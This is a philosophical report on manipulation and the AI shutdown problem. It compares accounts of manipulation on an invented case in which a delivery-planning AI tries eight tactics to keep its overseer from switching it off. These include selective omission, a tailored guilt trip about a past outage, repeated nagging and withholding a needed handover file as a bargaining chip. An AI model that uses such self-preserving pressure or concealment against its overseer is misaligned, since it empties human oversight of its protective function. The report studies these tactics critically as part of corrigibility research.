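# Manipulation and rational persuasion when an AI argues against its own shutdown

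## The question and eight statements to test it on

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial intelligence that does useful work and still lets people switch it off when they want to. A simple program poses no such problem, because it has no way of interfering with its own switch. The difficulty starts with systems that pursue a goal, have some grasp of the people around them and can act on those people. Such a system need not value its own existence in order to resist. Most goals are easier to reach for a machine that is still running or, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (To speak of an AI as wanting or favouring something is, on the most cautious reading, only to say that it acts as if it did. The shutdown problem needs no more than that.)

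An AI might resist shutdown by disabling its off switch or copying itself to another server, but talking is easier for an AI that already exchanges text with people. *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), includes promises and threats among the means an advanced AI might use. It also cites research from 2022 in which language models said they wanted to avoid shutdown because it would keep them from their goals. In this report, "shutdown speech" means anything an AI says to the people deciding whether to switch it off that could affect their decision, and the "overseer" is the person with the authority to switch it off. Some shutdown speech helps the overseer, such as a warning that the machine is halfway through moving a dangerous load. Other shutdown speech would in effect take the decision away from her, even though she could still switch the AI off. The usual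 word for this is manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Two conditions on an AI that can talk

The best-known rule comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. They call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. They add that most goals one could give an AI would reward it for manipulating or deceiving its programmers.

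Thornley's requirements are narrower. His agents must shut down when someone presses the button, must not "try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button", and must otherwise pursue their goals competently. He leaves out the requirements to repair the button, accept design changes and pass good behaviour on to successors. His model gives the agent three options. If it chooses Leave, the humans keep total control of the button, and the agent assigns some probability *g* to their pressing it. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. Thornley wants the agent to choose Leave. In the older paper, Soares and colleagues also require that the AI's goals give it no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

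Shutdown indifference is a property of an AI's goals, not its conduct. The AI is designed so that, by its own goals, it gains nothing from being shut down or from staying on. Soares and colleagues examined a version that credits the AI, on shutdown, with whatever it expected to gain by continuing. They found that the AI would no longer give anything up to lower the chance of shutdown, but would have a reason to cause its own shutdown whenever it learned that continuing would gain it less than expected.

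Thornley's condition doesn't need a theory of manipulation, though it does need a way to tell when an AI is trying to shift a probability, which may be hard enough. The clause from Soares and colleagues depends heavily on the word "manipulate", which it leaves undefined. If the word covers every influence on the programmers, the clause forbids an AI to mention that stopping now will leave a load hanging from a crane. It also conflicts with the requirement to report broken safety measures, since a report is an influence too. If the word means only deceiving, it adds nothing to "deceive", which appears next to it. The clause therefore makes sense only if manipulation includes something besides deception but not all influence, and whoever applies it needs to know where the boundary is.

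Soares and colleagues do write down a formula for one kind of manipulative act, and they are candid about how little it settles. Let *v*(*a*) be the value of an action *a* by the AI's working goal, on the assumption that nobody presses the button, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that somebody presses it after *a*. Compare an ordinary action *d* with a suspect action *m*. The formula is

*v*(*d*) > *v*(*m*) and *p*(*d*) > *p*(*m*).

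Under the formula, an action is suspect if the AI gives something up by taking it and it makes shutdown less likely. These conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, as they point out. An AI might take extra trouble to make sure that a system it has built is corrigible, and its programmers might then conclude that they have less need of the shutdown button. That action fits the formula, but nobody would call it manipulation. A flattering lie doesn't fit if the AI gives up nothing by telling it, because the first inequality fails. The formula measures what the AI gives up and the effect on shutdown, but not how the action produces that effect, which is presumably what the word "manipulate" was meant to capture.

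A loose definition also does harm once engineers build it into a system. Soares and colleagues consider adding a penalty for manipulation to an AI that still has a motive to mislead. They argue that the AI would just search for odd ways, not covered by the definition, to change the programmers' beliefs. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They recommend building a system that never has the motive. This is a good argument against relying on a definition to constrain an AI, but someone still needs a definition to judge whether the finished system manipulates people, and an overseer reading a message may have little else to go on.

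### Three kinds of influence

Rational persuasion is influencing someone by giving reasons and evidence that they can weigh for themselves. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that gets its user to exercise by explaining how it benefits the heart. They regard such persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects the listener as a competent reasoner, though they allow that it can do harm. They also doubt that giving false reasons counts as rational persuasion. Someone who says "let's go to the beach, the weather is nice" on a rainy day engages the listener's reasoning but offers only an apparent reason.

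Coercion is influencing someone by a threat serious enough to leave no reasonable alternative. Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it can also work by physical force. For speech, only threats matter. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Robert Nozick, in a 1969 article that still shapes the debate, distinguished two baselines for judging whether someone is made worse or better off: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers,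 so the slave counts as threatened. Critics have objected to making the distinction depend so heavily on a preference, but the example does show that a speaker cannot turn a threat into an offer just by choosing the wording.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Without that last condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, the word would cover showing a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs to someone who already knows the risks, and perhaps even dressing well for a job interview. If manipulation were also always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate form of influence, a conclusion few people would accept. The condition makes the definition safer, but it doesn't explain what people object to, which is what the rival accounts of manipulation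 try to do.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The encyclopedia separates two questions that people confuse in ordinary talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Most philosophers decline to settle both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide. Allen Wood argues against that definition because moral reasoning should point to facts about a situation that give us grounds for condemning it, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot supply such facts. His objection matters in practice for shutdown speech, because an overseer who knew only that the AI must avoid wrongful influence would not know which sentences to worry about. Gabriel and colleagues also choose definitions that leave the moral verdict open.

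The evaluation question, treated separately, has several possible answers. Manipulation might be wrong whatever the consequences. It might always count against an act but sometimes be outweighed. Or it might normally count against an act but not count at all in certain settings, such as bluffing in a card game. Few philosophers hold the first view, usually because of cases like that of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

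The corrigibility clause fits poorly with this literature because it makes no exception for good causes. If a well-aimed guilt trip would stop a tired overseer from making a mistake that costs lives, many philosophers would say that a human colleague could be justified in using it, but the clause forbids the AI to do so. One argument for this difference is that the AI would be the one to decide whether an exception applied, and people want an off switch precisely because the AI's goals may be faulty in ways it does not recognise. If that is right, an AI under such a rule has little use for a theory of justified manipulation and mainly needs to identify which acts are manipulative. The evaluation question still matters to the people who write the rule, who need to know what is bad about manipulation, if only to judge what they lose when the rule also stops some harmless speech.

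### The hospital case

The following case is an invention, made up for this text as a common test for the rival accounts.

An AI plans medicine deliveries for a group of hospitals. An audit has found unexplained changes in its logs, and the overseer has decided to switch it off at 17:00. Stopping will leave 40 deliveries for her staff to plan by hand. That takes six hours, or one hour if they have a handover file, which the AI can write in ten minutes. Last year the system suffered an outage, and the overseer took the blame for it. The AI has access to all of these facts. Before 17:00 it does one of eight things:

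- S1: It warns her that 40 deliveries are still unplanned, and offers to write the handover file.
- S2: It gives a balanced argument about whether to stop, including the case for stopping, and says openly that it favours continuing.
- S3: It tells her only the facts that favour continuing, all of them true, and never mentions the file.
- S4: It says, "Please don't, I am afraid."
- S5: It reminds her, truthfully, of last year's outage. It has chosen this fact because her record shows that she reacts to blame.
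- S6: It sends her the argument in S2 again every ten minutes until she gives way.
- S7: It refuses to write the file unless she postpones the shutdown.
- S8: It sends her a forty-page argument that the audit is mistaken. The argument is open about its aim and contains no statement that the AI believes to be false. She cannot check it in time, and it convinces her.

The case leaves open whether the audit has found a real fault. The changes in the logs might be tampering, a software error or something harmless. The overseer does not know which, so anyone who defends an account of manipulation that depends on the answer must explain how she could apply that account at ten to five.

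Several of the statements differ from another in only one way. S6 uses the same words as S2 but repeats them. S1 and S3 are both entirely true, but a reader of S3 will think that stopping means losing six hours of planning, when it need only mean losing one. S5 is a single true sentence that a tactful colleague could have said, and only the way the AI chose it sets it apart. S8 is as open as S2 and may be just as sincere, but it is too long for her to assess before the deadline. S4 contains no argument, although it might report something real.

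### What a successful account must do

A successful account must pass S1 and S2, stop S7, and give a reasoned verdict on the other five.

S1 has to pass because it makes the shutdown safer. The overseer learns from it what is at stake, and it reduces the time lost by going ahead by five hours. It can affect the timing, since she may well wait ten minutes for the file. But if S1 were ruled out, the AI could not assist with its own orderly shutdown, as Soares and colleagues hope a corrigible system would.

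S2 is about as close to rational persuasion as an interested party can come. The overseer gets the arguments on both sides and learns that she should discount what the speaker says. But the AI is still trying to change her mind, which a strict reading of Thornley's condition forbids. S2 passes only in the sense that it does not manipulate her. Whether a rule should forbid every attempt to influence the decision is a separate dispute.

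In S7 the AI uses the hospital's own deliveries to bargain. It could call this an offer to hand over the file if the overseer postpones the shutdown. If no system of this kind had ever written a handover file, the normal course of events would even support that description. But by the moral baseline S7 is a threat, because the AI has no right to withhold a file that the hospitals need, and the overseer ends up worse off than she should be. Nozick's rule uses the course of events she would prefer, which is surely the one where she simply gets the file, so it makes S7 a threat as well.

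It is less clear whether S7 amounts to coercion. Six hours of planning by hand would be unpleasant for the staff, but S7 leaves them no reasonable alternative only if some of the medicines cannot wait that long. Kiener also describes a dispute over whether a failed attempt counts as coercion. It should count when judging an AI's conduct, because an overseer who is unmoved by S7 has still learned something alarming about the system. A theorist may therefore rule out S7 as coercion, or as manipulation because it applies pressure, but an account fails if it permits S7 on the ground that it fits neither category.

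S3, S4, S5, S6 and S8 have no agreed answers, and people's intuitions about them differ. Anyone giving a reasoned verdict on one of them must name the feature that makes it acceptable or not, and apply the same standard to other statements with that feature. For example, anyone who calls S5 manipulative because the AI selected a fact for its effect must explain why selecting the facts in S1 was not manipulative. They may also reply that the verdict depends on something the case leaves open, such as what the AI intended or whether it can feel fear. That reply is fair if they have some idea of how the overseer could find out.

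## Manipulation as bypassing reason

Perhaps the most natural idea about manipulation is that it bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion depends on the listener to understand reasons, test them and act on the result. If manipulation is the opposite, it should make no use of those abilities. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that this view is false, while regarding it as the dominant one in the philosophical literature, if any is.

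The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a version of this view. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The contrast fits the hospital case well. In S7 the AI takes an option away from the overseer by withholding the handover file, so she can no longer stop the system at 17:00 and lose only one hour. S5 leaves her options unchanged, so if anything is wrong with it, the fault must lie in how it gets her to choose among them.

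The view also explains why manipulating an overseer is objectionable. People give an overseer a switch because they want somebody's assessment of the AI to determine whether it keeps running. If the AI can get the outcome it favours without that assessment, the switch still works but no longer protects anyone. In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, the philosopher Eric Cave defends a general principle of this kind, that people should not threaten each other's capacity to add, drop, reorder or keep their motives on the basis of reflection. He finds versions of it in Mill, in David Gauthier's contractarian theory and in Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, which agree on little else. Cave treats the principle as one moral constraint among several, so an act can violate it and still be right on balance.

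In his earlier work on appeals to unconscious motives, Cave distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things she consciously favours, from motives that can move her without her knowing. In one of his examples, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play stirs up his companion's buried compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the opening. S5 may work in the same way, depending on the overseer. It appeals to a concern if she knows that she dreads blame and chooses to give that some weight, but to an unconscious motive if the dread moves her without her noticing. Her record doesn't settle which, because it shows only that she reacts.

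### Three readings of "bypass"

On the literal reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour with no deliberation at all. The standard example is subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second at a time. The study was a hoax, as Cave recounts, but within a few years Australia, Britain and the United States banned the technique. If the technique worked as Vicary claimed, it would be a clear case of manipulation.

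By this standard, none of the eight statements is manipulation, because the overseer reads, understands and thinks about each one, even if she thinks badly. S7 even requires her to work out what will happen if she refuses. A defender of the literal reading can still try to condemn S7 as coercion, but if the medicines can all wait, S7 passes and the account fails. Guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail would also pass, because none of them completely prevents deliberation.

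Words can occasionally bypass reason in the literal sense. Cave's main example is a pickup artist who asks a waitress questions that make her recall past feelings of attraction, then uses a kind of hypnotic conditioning to attach those feelings to himself. An AI that had spent a year pairing a certain phrase with relief from stress might do something similar, but nothing like that happens in the hospital case.

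On the loose reading, any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation bypasses her reason. S4 is then manipulation because the plea contains no argument. S6 is too, at least from the second message onwards, because repeating an argument doesn't make it better. S5 probably is as well, because the overseer hardly needs to be told about the outage and the AI is counting on the reminder to hurt. S1, S2 and S3 all give her reasons. Even S7 does, because a threat gives its target a good reason to comply. S8 is hard to classify because it consists of argument that she has no time to assess.

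The loose reading condemns too much besides S4. Under it, graphic health warnings, such as the picture of a smoker's lungs, also count as manipulation. So do appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she is about to do, and which often work more by feeling than by fact. A colleague might ask the overseer to picture herself as a patient waiting for one of the 40 deliveries. It is hard to believe that he has manipulated her. One could insist that he has, but harmlessly. As the encyclopedia points out, someone would then have to explain what separates harmless manipulation from the harmful kind.

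A defender may object that the loose reading divides reason from emotion too sharply. Fear of a real danger is part of taking it seriously, and an overseer who felt nothing at the thought of patients without medicine would be missing something. On the broad reading, fitting emotion counts as rational, and only an appeal to unfitting emotion bypasses reason. The health warnings and the colleague both pass. S6 still fails, since weariness has no bearing on whether the audit is right. But the verdict on S4 now depends on whether pity for this AI is fitting, which is a separate dispute. The verdict on S5 depends on whether last year's outage ought to weigh on the overseer today. Some of her unease is warranted if the outage followed an abrupt stop like the one she is planning, but probably none is if it had an unrelated cause. The verdicts on the other five statements don't change. The broad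 reading avoids absurd results, but whoever applies it must already know which appeals to emotion are acceptable, and that is close to what the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to help them determine.

### Manipulating someone with good reasons

None of these readings gives grounds for objecting to influence that works through a person's own reasoning, but Gorin thinks such influence can also be manipulative. He defines a person's rational capacities as her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, judge her options by her beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on her conclusions. He allows his opponents to say that manipulation either bypasses or subverts these capacities, then tries increasingly generous senses of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each.

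Subverting someone's reason might mean putting her in a state of mind that stops it working properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security bill. This definition leaves out a doctor who does not want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who demands it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides against it. He has exploited a bias she already had, without disturbing her mind. Subverting reason might instead mean stopping it from helping a person achieve her own ends. This covers the doctor but not Gorin's next example, in which James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. James brings him the most powerful arguments against God's existence, and Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself.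 Given what he believed, Jacques reasoned properly. Anyone who still thinks that manipulation must subvert reason can only reply that Jacques had no good reason to die, and that the proper job of reason is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe.

Gorin answers this with the case of Green, a presidential candidate who thinks global warming is the most serious problem of the day and is running only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she openly made this the centre of her platform, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters and decides in advance to adopt whatever policies will help her win, whether or not she supports them. She keeps her own position only on emissions. She argues persuasively for the popular policies, wins, and starts to put through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose.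 Gorin adds that the popular policies were in fact correct, so the voters heard good arguments for good policies and voted accordingly. In his view, Green manipulated the voters even though she neither bypassed their reason nor led it astray.

A defender of the bypassing view can dispute this case by saying that the voters' reasoning did go astray, because they would have wanted to know what Green cared about most and she made sure the campaign was about other things. Gorin has a clearer example, in which someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving the victim sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell it. The victim's trust was reasonable and did no damage, but one may doubt whether the victim was manipulated or only prepared for manipulation. Even with these doubts, the examples make it hard to maintain that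 a message isn't manipulative just because it works by giving reasons.

S3 does not bypass the overseer's reason on any of the three readings, because she reasons correctly from the facts it gives her. The idea of subversion fits S3 better, since the missing file misleads her about what would be lost by stopping the AI. But if the changes in the logs are harmless and she would do best to let the AI continue, S3 leads her to the decision that the facts support, much as Green's speeches led the voters. Anyone who judges subversion by what the target really has reason to do must then conclude that S3 does not subvert her reason. It would be strange if the omission were acceptable just because the log changes were harmless. The overseer also could not apply this test until she knew what the audit had found, and by then she would hardly need it.

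The AI in S8 also influences her through her reasoning, as far as she has time to reason. Gorin's cases suggest that this is not enough to rule out manipulation, since the AI might have picked its forty pages because they were likely to persuade her, without caring whether the argument was sound. But the cases do not show that S8 is manipulative either. Green and the would-be liar both hide their main purpose, as James presumably does, whereas the AI in S8 is open about its aim. If those cases are manipulative because of the concealment, they support an account of manipulation as covert influence.

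### Testimony and mental shortcuts

The view also risks counting innocent influences as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, takes bypassing rationality to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, and points out that much of ordinary life does this. One of his examples is testimony, since people usually accept what a speaker tells them if they think she is credible. Another is heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly with little information. Someone asked which of two cities is larger may simply pick the one she has heard of, which is sensible as long as larger cities tend to be better known. A speaker who prompts a listener to use such a shortcut need not be manipulating her.

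The overseer will probably take S1's figure of 40 deliveries on the AI's word and act on it within minutes. If accepting a claim on trust bypasses reason, then S1 is manipulation, and no account of manipulation that implies this is acceptable.

Klenk says that people accept testimony when they have judged the source to be credible, so a defender can reply that this judgement is where reason comes in. The reply protects S1, particularly as anyone can count the deliveries. It also makes S8 look odd, because the overseer had no time to check the forty pages and must have trusted the author to some extent, just when an audit had given her grounds for doubt. If she noticed this, she could put the document aside until somebody had checked it, and go ahead with the shutdown in the meantime.

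### A narrower definition

Cave answers the charge of overbreadth with a narrow definition. One person bypasses another's rationality by changing her motives in a way that prevents her from changing them on the basis of beliefs that, if true, would give her factual considerations in favour of the change. The beliefs can be false and the considerations poor. Testimony therefore engages rationality, because it supplies beliefs. So does a suitor's pretence of enjoying a dull story, an example Cave takes from the philosopher Sarah Buss, who argues that early courtship nearly always involves some manipulation. Cave accepts that an outright lie also engages rationality in this sense, as does getting someone to give a real consideration far more weight than it deserves.

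That may not matter much for a rule like the one Soares and colleagues propose, which forbids deception separately. S5 and S6 are a bigger problem because neither of the two prohibitions would cover them. Neither has to contain a falsehood, and neither gives the overseer a new motive.

Cave concedes that his definition misses such cases. He imagines Pat, who has resolved to go a month without sex to think about whether to stay with Sam. One evening Sam sets out to charm Pat, and Pat's desire eventually overwhelms the resolution. In a familiar sense Sam has bypassed Pat's reason, but only by strengthening a desire Pat already had, so the definition does not apply. The overseer who gives in to the sixth copy of the same argument is in a similar position, since she wanted some peace all along. Cave concludes that no single account is likely to cover every objectionable seduction and that combining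 several looks more promising. Other philosophers still define manipulation by its relation to reason but drop the idea of bypassing. Jason Hanna, for example, suggests that at least some manipulation consists in using non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse, which would not include a health warning that makes it better.

The bypass view is more convincing as an explanation of what people resent in manipulation than as a way of detecting it. David Enoch's *How nudging upsets autonomy* is helpful here, although it is about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions. Enoch distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, roughly having the decision in one's own hands, from autonomy as non-alienation, roughly living by what one cares about. He argues that a nudge need not violate either, but that it cuts the connection between them,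 so that the person no longer achieves non-alienation through sovereignty. Suppose S5 makes the overseer postpone the shutdown, and she would have postponed it anyway after an hour's calm thought. She controlled the switch throughout and got the outcome she would have chosen, but she got it because the AI knew where she was vulnerable. If she found out, she would have reason to question every earlier decision she had made about the system, including the ones that turned out well.

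## Manipulation as hidden influence

In S5, the overseer has something to find out only because the AI didn't tell her its reason for the reminder. Some philosophers think an influence is manipulative because it is hidden in this way, not because it damages the target's reasoning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. The paper discusses online advertising and campaigning after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled voters from Facebook data, but its definition applies equally offline. The political theorist Alan Ware had suggested something similar in 1981, arguing that the target of manipulation either doesn't know how someone else is affecting her choices or doesn't understand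 it.

Two of their examples show how the definition differs from one based on reason. In one, friends who want company use the finest martinis to tempt someone who ought not to drink, and he gives in. They have not manipulated him, because he knew what they were doing and could weigh the temptation against his reasons not to drink. In the other, friends learn that he plans to spend the evening drinking, which he agrees is a bad idea, and post articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will probably see them. He stays sober without learning why the articles appeared. These friends have manipulated him, even though he made the better decision. The definition also explains Gorin's case of the candidate Green, who hid her reason for choosing her policies.

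Nobody knows everything that influences her, so the definition needs a limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. The three authors answer that it need not, because people can generally rely on ordinary assumptions, and anyone who sees such a warning can guess its purpose and roughly how it works. An influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated on finding out. S1 passes because, although the overseer doesn't know how the AI composed its warning about the 40 deliveries, nothing about it would surprise her.

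### A condition that someone can check

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects this account but credits it with using concealment to distinguish manipulation from both coercion and seemingly unobjectionable influence. If an influence is open and the target goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion.

People who write rules for AI have a more practical reason to like the account. To enforce a rule against bypassing the overseer's reason, someone would have to know what went on in her head. To enforce a duty of disclosure, an inspector can start with what the AI sent. Advocates of algorithmic transparency want it for much this reason, as Klenk (2023) notes: it lets other people monitor, criticise and intervene in what an algorithm does. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney has a transparency proposal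 of his own, which goes with a different account of manipulation.)

Still, it is much easier to check that the AI made a disclosure than to check that the disclosure is true, because "I have left nothing out" is just another statement by the same AI. To test it, the inspector would need records of which files the AI opened and what it wrote before its final message. The audit has put the AI's logs in doubt, so the overseer has little reliable evidence to check a disclosure against when she most needs it.

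The definition would also be awkward in a rule because, strictly speaking, Susser and colleagues count manipulation as having succeeded only if the target remains unaware of it. Klenk objects that a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would then not be manipulating her if she saw through him, although he did exactly the same thing. He also fears that policymakers would respond by educating the targets instead of restraining the manipulators. Under the strict definition, the AI in S5 has not manipulated the overseer if the overseer notices what it is doing. A rule about an AI's conduct would surely do better to judge the attempt. Susser and colleagues go some way towards this themselves by recommending a focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they work in a given case.

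### Four things an AI could hide

An AI that argues against its own shutdown could hide that it wants to stay on, which facts it left out, why it chose this wording for this listener, and how many other arguments it tried first. A rule against hidden influence would forbid very different behavior depending on which of these it covers.

Suppose the AI has to disclose only that it wants to keep running. It says so outright in S2, S6 and S8, and makes it clear in S4 and S7 by pleading or bargaining for a postponement. In S1 it has no such wish to disclose, provided it sent the warning for the obvious reason. S3 and S5 give no hint of what the AI wants. Adding "I would prefer to keep running" to either message would meet the requirement, but the overseer would still know nothing about the handover file or how the AI had used her record.

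S3 violates a duty to disclose omissions. That duty cannot cover everything left out, because every message leaves out nearly everything. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen 2023) distinguishes deceiving someone from merely keeping her in the dark. It quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's condition that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that the speaker will provide it. An AI whose job is to plan deliveries has such an obligation to mention the handover file. Oddly, S7 does not violate the duty, because the AI names the file and says that it is withholding it.

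S5 contains no obvious omission, unless the AI has also withheld something like an unrelated cause for the outage. To catch S5, a rule must require the AI to disclose tailoring. The three authors describe a human equivalent, in which someone casually mentions during an argument something their partner still feels guilty about. It has no bearing on the dispute, and the speaker brings it up to wear the partner down. The partner knows about the past event but may not see why it has come up. Tailoring can't be objectionable in general, since any considerate writer explains a delay differently to a pharmacist and to an engineer. It is a problem when the listener would be surprised to learn the reason for it. The case does not specify why the AI pleaded fear in S4 or wrote forty pages in S8. S4 would also fail if the AI did so because her record showed a soft heart, and S8 would also fail if the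 AI did so because she could not finish the pages by 17:00.

The phrase "couldn't easily become aware of" is somewhat hard to apply here. If the overseer asked the AI why it had brought up the outage and it answered truthfully, she would know its reason at once. Whether S5 is hidden may therefore depend on how the AI would have answered a question she didn't think to ask at ten to five. A duty to volunteer the information avoids this difficulty.

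The case also doesn't specify how many drafts the AI tried, so any of the eight messages could be the best of a thousand. Even for S2, it could have written hundreds of balanced arguments, predicted her response to each and sent the one most likely to keep it running. How much such a search can achieve is a question about very persuasive speakers. But a large search is hidden by the test of ordinary assumptions, because most readers assume that a message is roughly what the writer first thought of, tidied up. If a rule covered this kind of search, S1 and S2 might each need only one more sentence to disclose it.

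### The reminder with its reason attached

Suppose the AI sends S5 and adds, "I chose this reminder because your record shows that you react to blame." The influence is no longer hidden, so by the definition of Susser and colleagues it is no longer manipulation. Bělohrad's variant of their account, in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), gives the same result. He holds that a manipulator conceals her intention, because she always projects aims other than her real ones. He grants that manipulation can still work when the victim sees through it. His test is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about what she intends, and the AI has just been explicit.

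The added sentence helps the overseer, who can then discount her guilt, ask a colleague's opinion, or wonder why an AI under audit was studying her record. But S5 works because the outage still hurts, not because she has a false belief about the AI's motives, and it may hurt just as much when she knows why the AI mentioned it. Cohen makes a similar reply to Bělohrad, using the example of open-label placebos, which accumulating evidence suggests have an effect even though doctors tell patients they are placebos. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online targeting who knows exactly why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans for children, but she still starts to doubt herself.

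Zaire is an invented case, and the placebo example doesn't involve a guilt trip, so neither settles how a disclosed reminder would affect an overseer. An experiment could settle this by comparing how often overseers postpone a shutdown after no reminder, after S5 alone, and after S5 with its explanation. If overseers who received the explanation postponed as often as those who received no reminder, disclosure would have removed the influence.

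Even then, it would be strange to call the message innocent. In the second sentence, the AI tells the overseer that it included the first because of her weakness. Knowing this, it could have left the first sentence out. If the outage is relevant to today's decision, the AI could have given that as its reason for mentioning it. Disclosure removes the deceit, but the AI is still trying to use her guilt, and that seems wrong for some reason other than concealment.

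*Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) argues that disclosure can itself serve to manipulate. Klenk summarises the worry as one about normalisation, since telling people how an algorithm works may accustom them to behaviour that benefits whoever runs it. An overseer who reads every week that the AI has chosen its words to suit her anxieties may stop minding.

### Open pressure and deniability

The standard objection to the hidden-influence account is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though their targets can hardly fail to notice them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teenager nags for a new phone, and the parent knows exactly what the teenager is after. S4, S6 and S7 are just as open, so they pass the hidden-influence test.

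The three authors accept this consequence. They argue that a target who knows what is happening either cannot resist, and is coerced, or can resist, and makes her own decision, though for bad reasons. Cohen finds the appeal to coercion implausible. Drug companies often choose very attractive sales representatives to visit doctors, who know what the visits are for and prescribe the drugs anyway. Nobody would say that the companies coerced them. Similarly, an overseer who gave in to the sixth copy of S2 could not tell an inquiry that she had no choice. The other half of the argument implies that S7 is not manipulative whenever the medicines can wait, so an AI could openly bargain with the hospitals' deliveries without manipulating anyone.

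Another reply is that manipulators need not hide their intentions completely, as long as they can deny them. Whitfield's (2022) definition in *On the concept of political manipulation* requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. The reply covers some transparent cases too, because an intention can be obvious and still deniable. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother objects to something trivial that is none of her business by asking her daughter how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees through it, but the mother can always say that she was only being honest about her feelings. S5 is deniable in the same way, since the AI could claim to have mentioned a relevant precedent.

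The appeal to deniability doesn't work for nagging. The encyclopedia doubts that nagging and peer pressure succeed, or count as manipulation, only when the people doing it can plausibly deny what they want, and S6 supports that doubt. The AI declared in the first copy of its message that it favours continuing. By the third copy it has nothing left to deny, but this doesn't make the fourth more acceptable. A rule against deniable influence would even favour an AI that announced at the start that it would write every ten minutes until she agreed. Deniability helps the account cover the subtler guilt trips, but anyone who wants to condemn S6 and S7 as manipulation has to explain what is wrong with pressure that everyone can see.

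### A disclosure too long to read

Suppose finally that the AI discloses everything. At 16:50 it sends its message together with all the facts it left out, every entry it consulted in the overseer's record, and two thousand drafts with the predicted effect of each. She can't read it all by 17:00. By the definition of Susser and colleagues, the influence is probably still hidden, because she could not *easily* become aware of it. That seems right, though it makes the account somewhat less practical. An inspector can easily check whether the AI attached a disclosure, but deciding whether this overseer could have understood it in ten minutes requires a judgement about her mind, which the rule was meant to avoid.

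The AI could write a summary, but then it would again be choosing what to leave out. A rule could limit that choice by fixing a few short questions in advance: whether the AI favours one outcome, whether it has left out anything that would make the other one easier, whether it used what it knows about the reader, and how many versions it compared. Honest answers would be short, and in S3 she would learn about the handover file from the second. They would help her less in S8, where she would learn how the AI had produced its forty pages but not whether the audit was mistaken. Somebody would still have to read the pages to find that out. The full record would be more useful to the auditors, who could go through it the next day with the AI switched off.

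## Manipulation as exploiting weakness or applying pressure

An AI can disclose everything and still nag, bargain or play on guilt. Joel Rudinow's 1978 analysis of manipulation, one of the earliest in philosophy, is broad enough to cover all three. He proposed that people attempt manipulation when they try to influence someone "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

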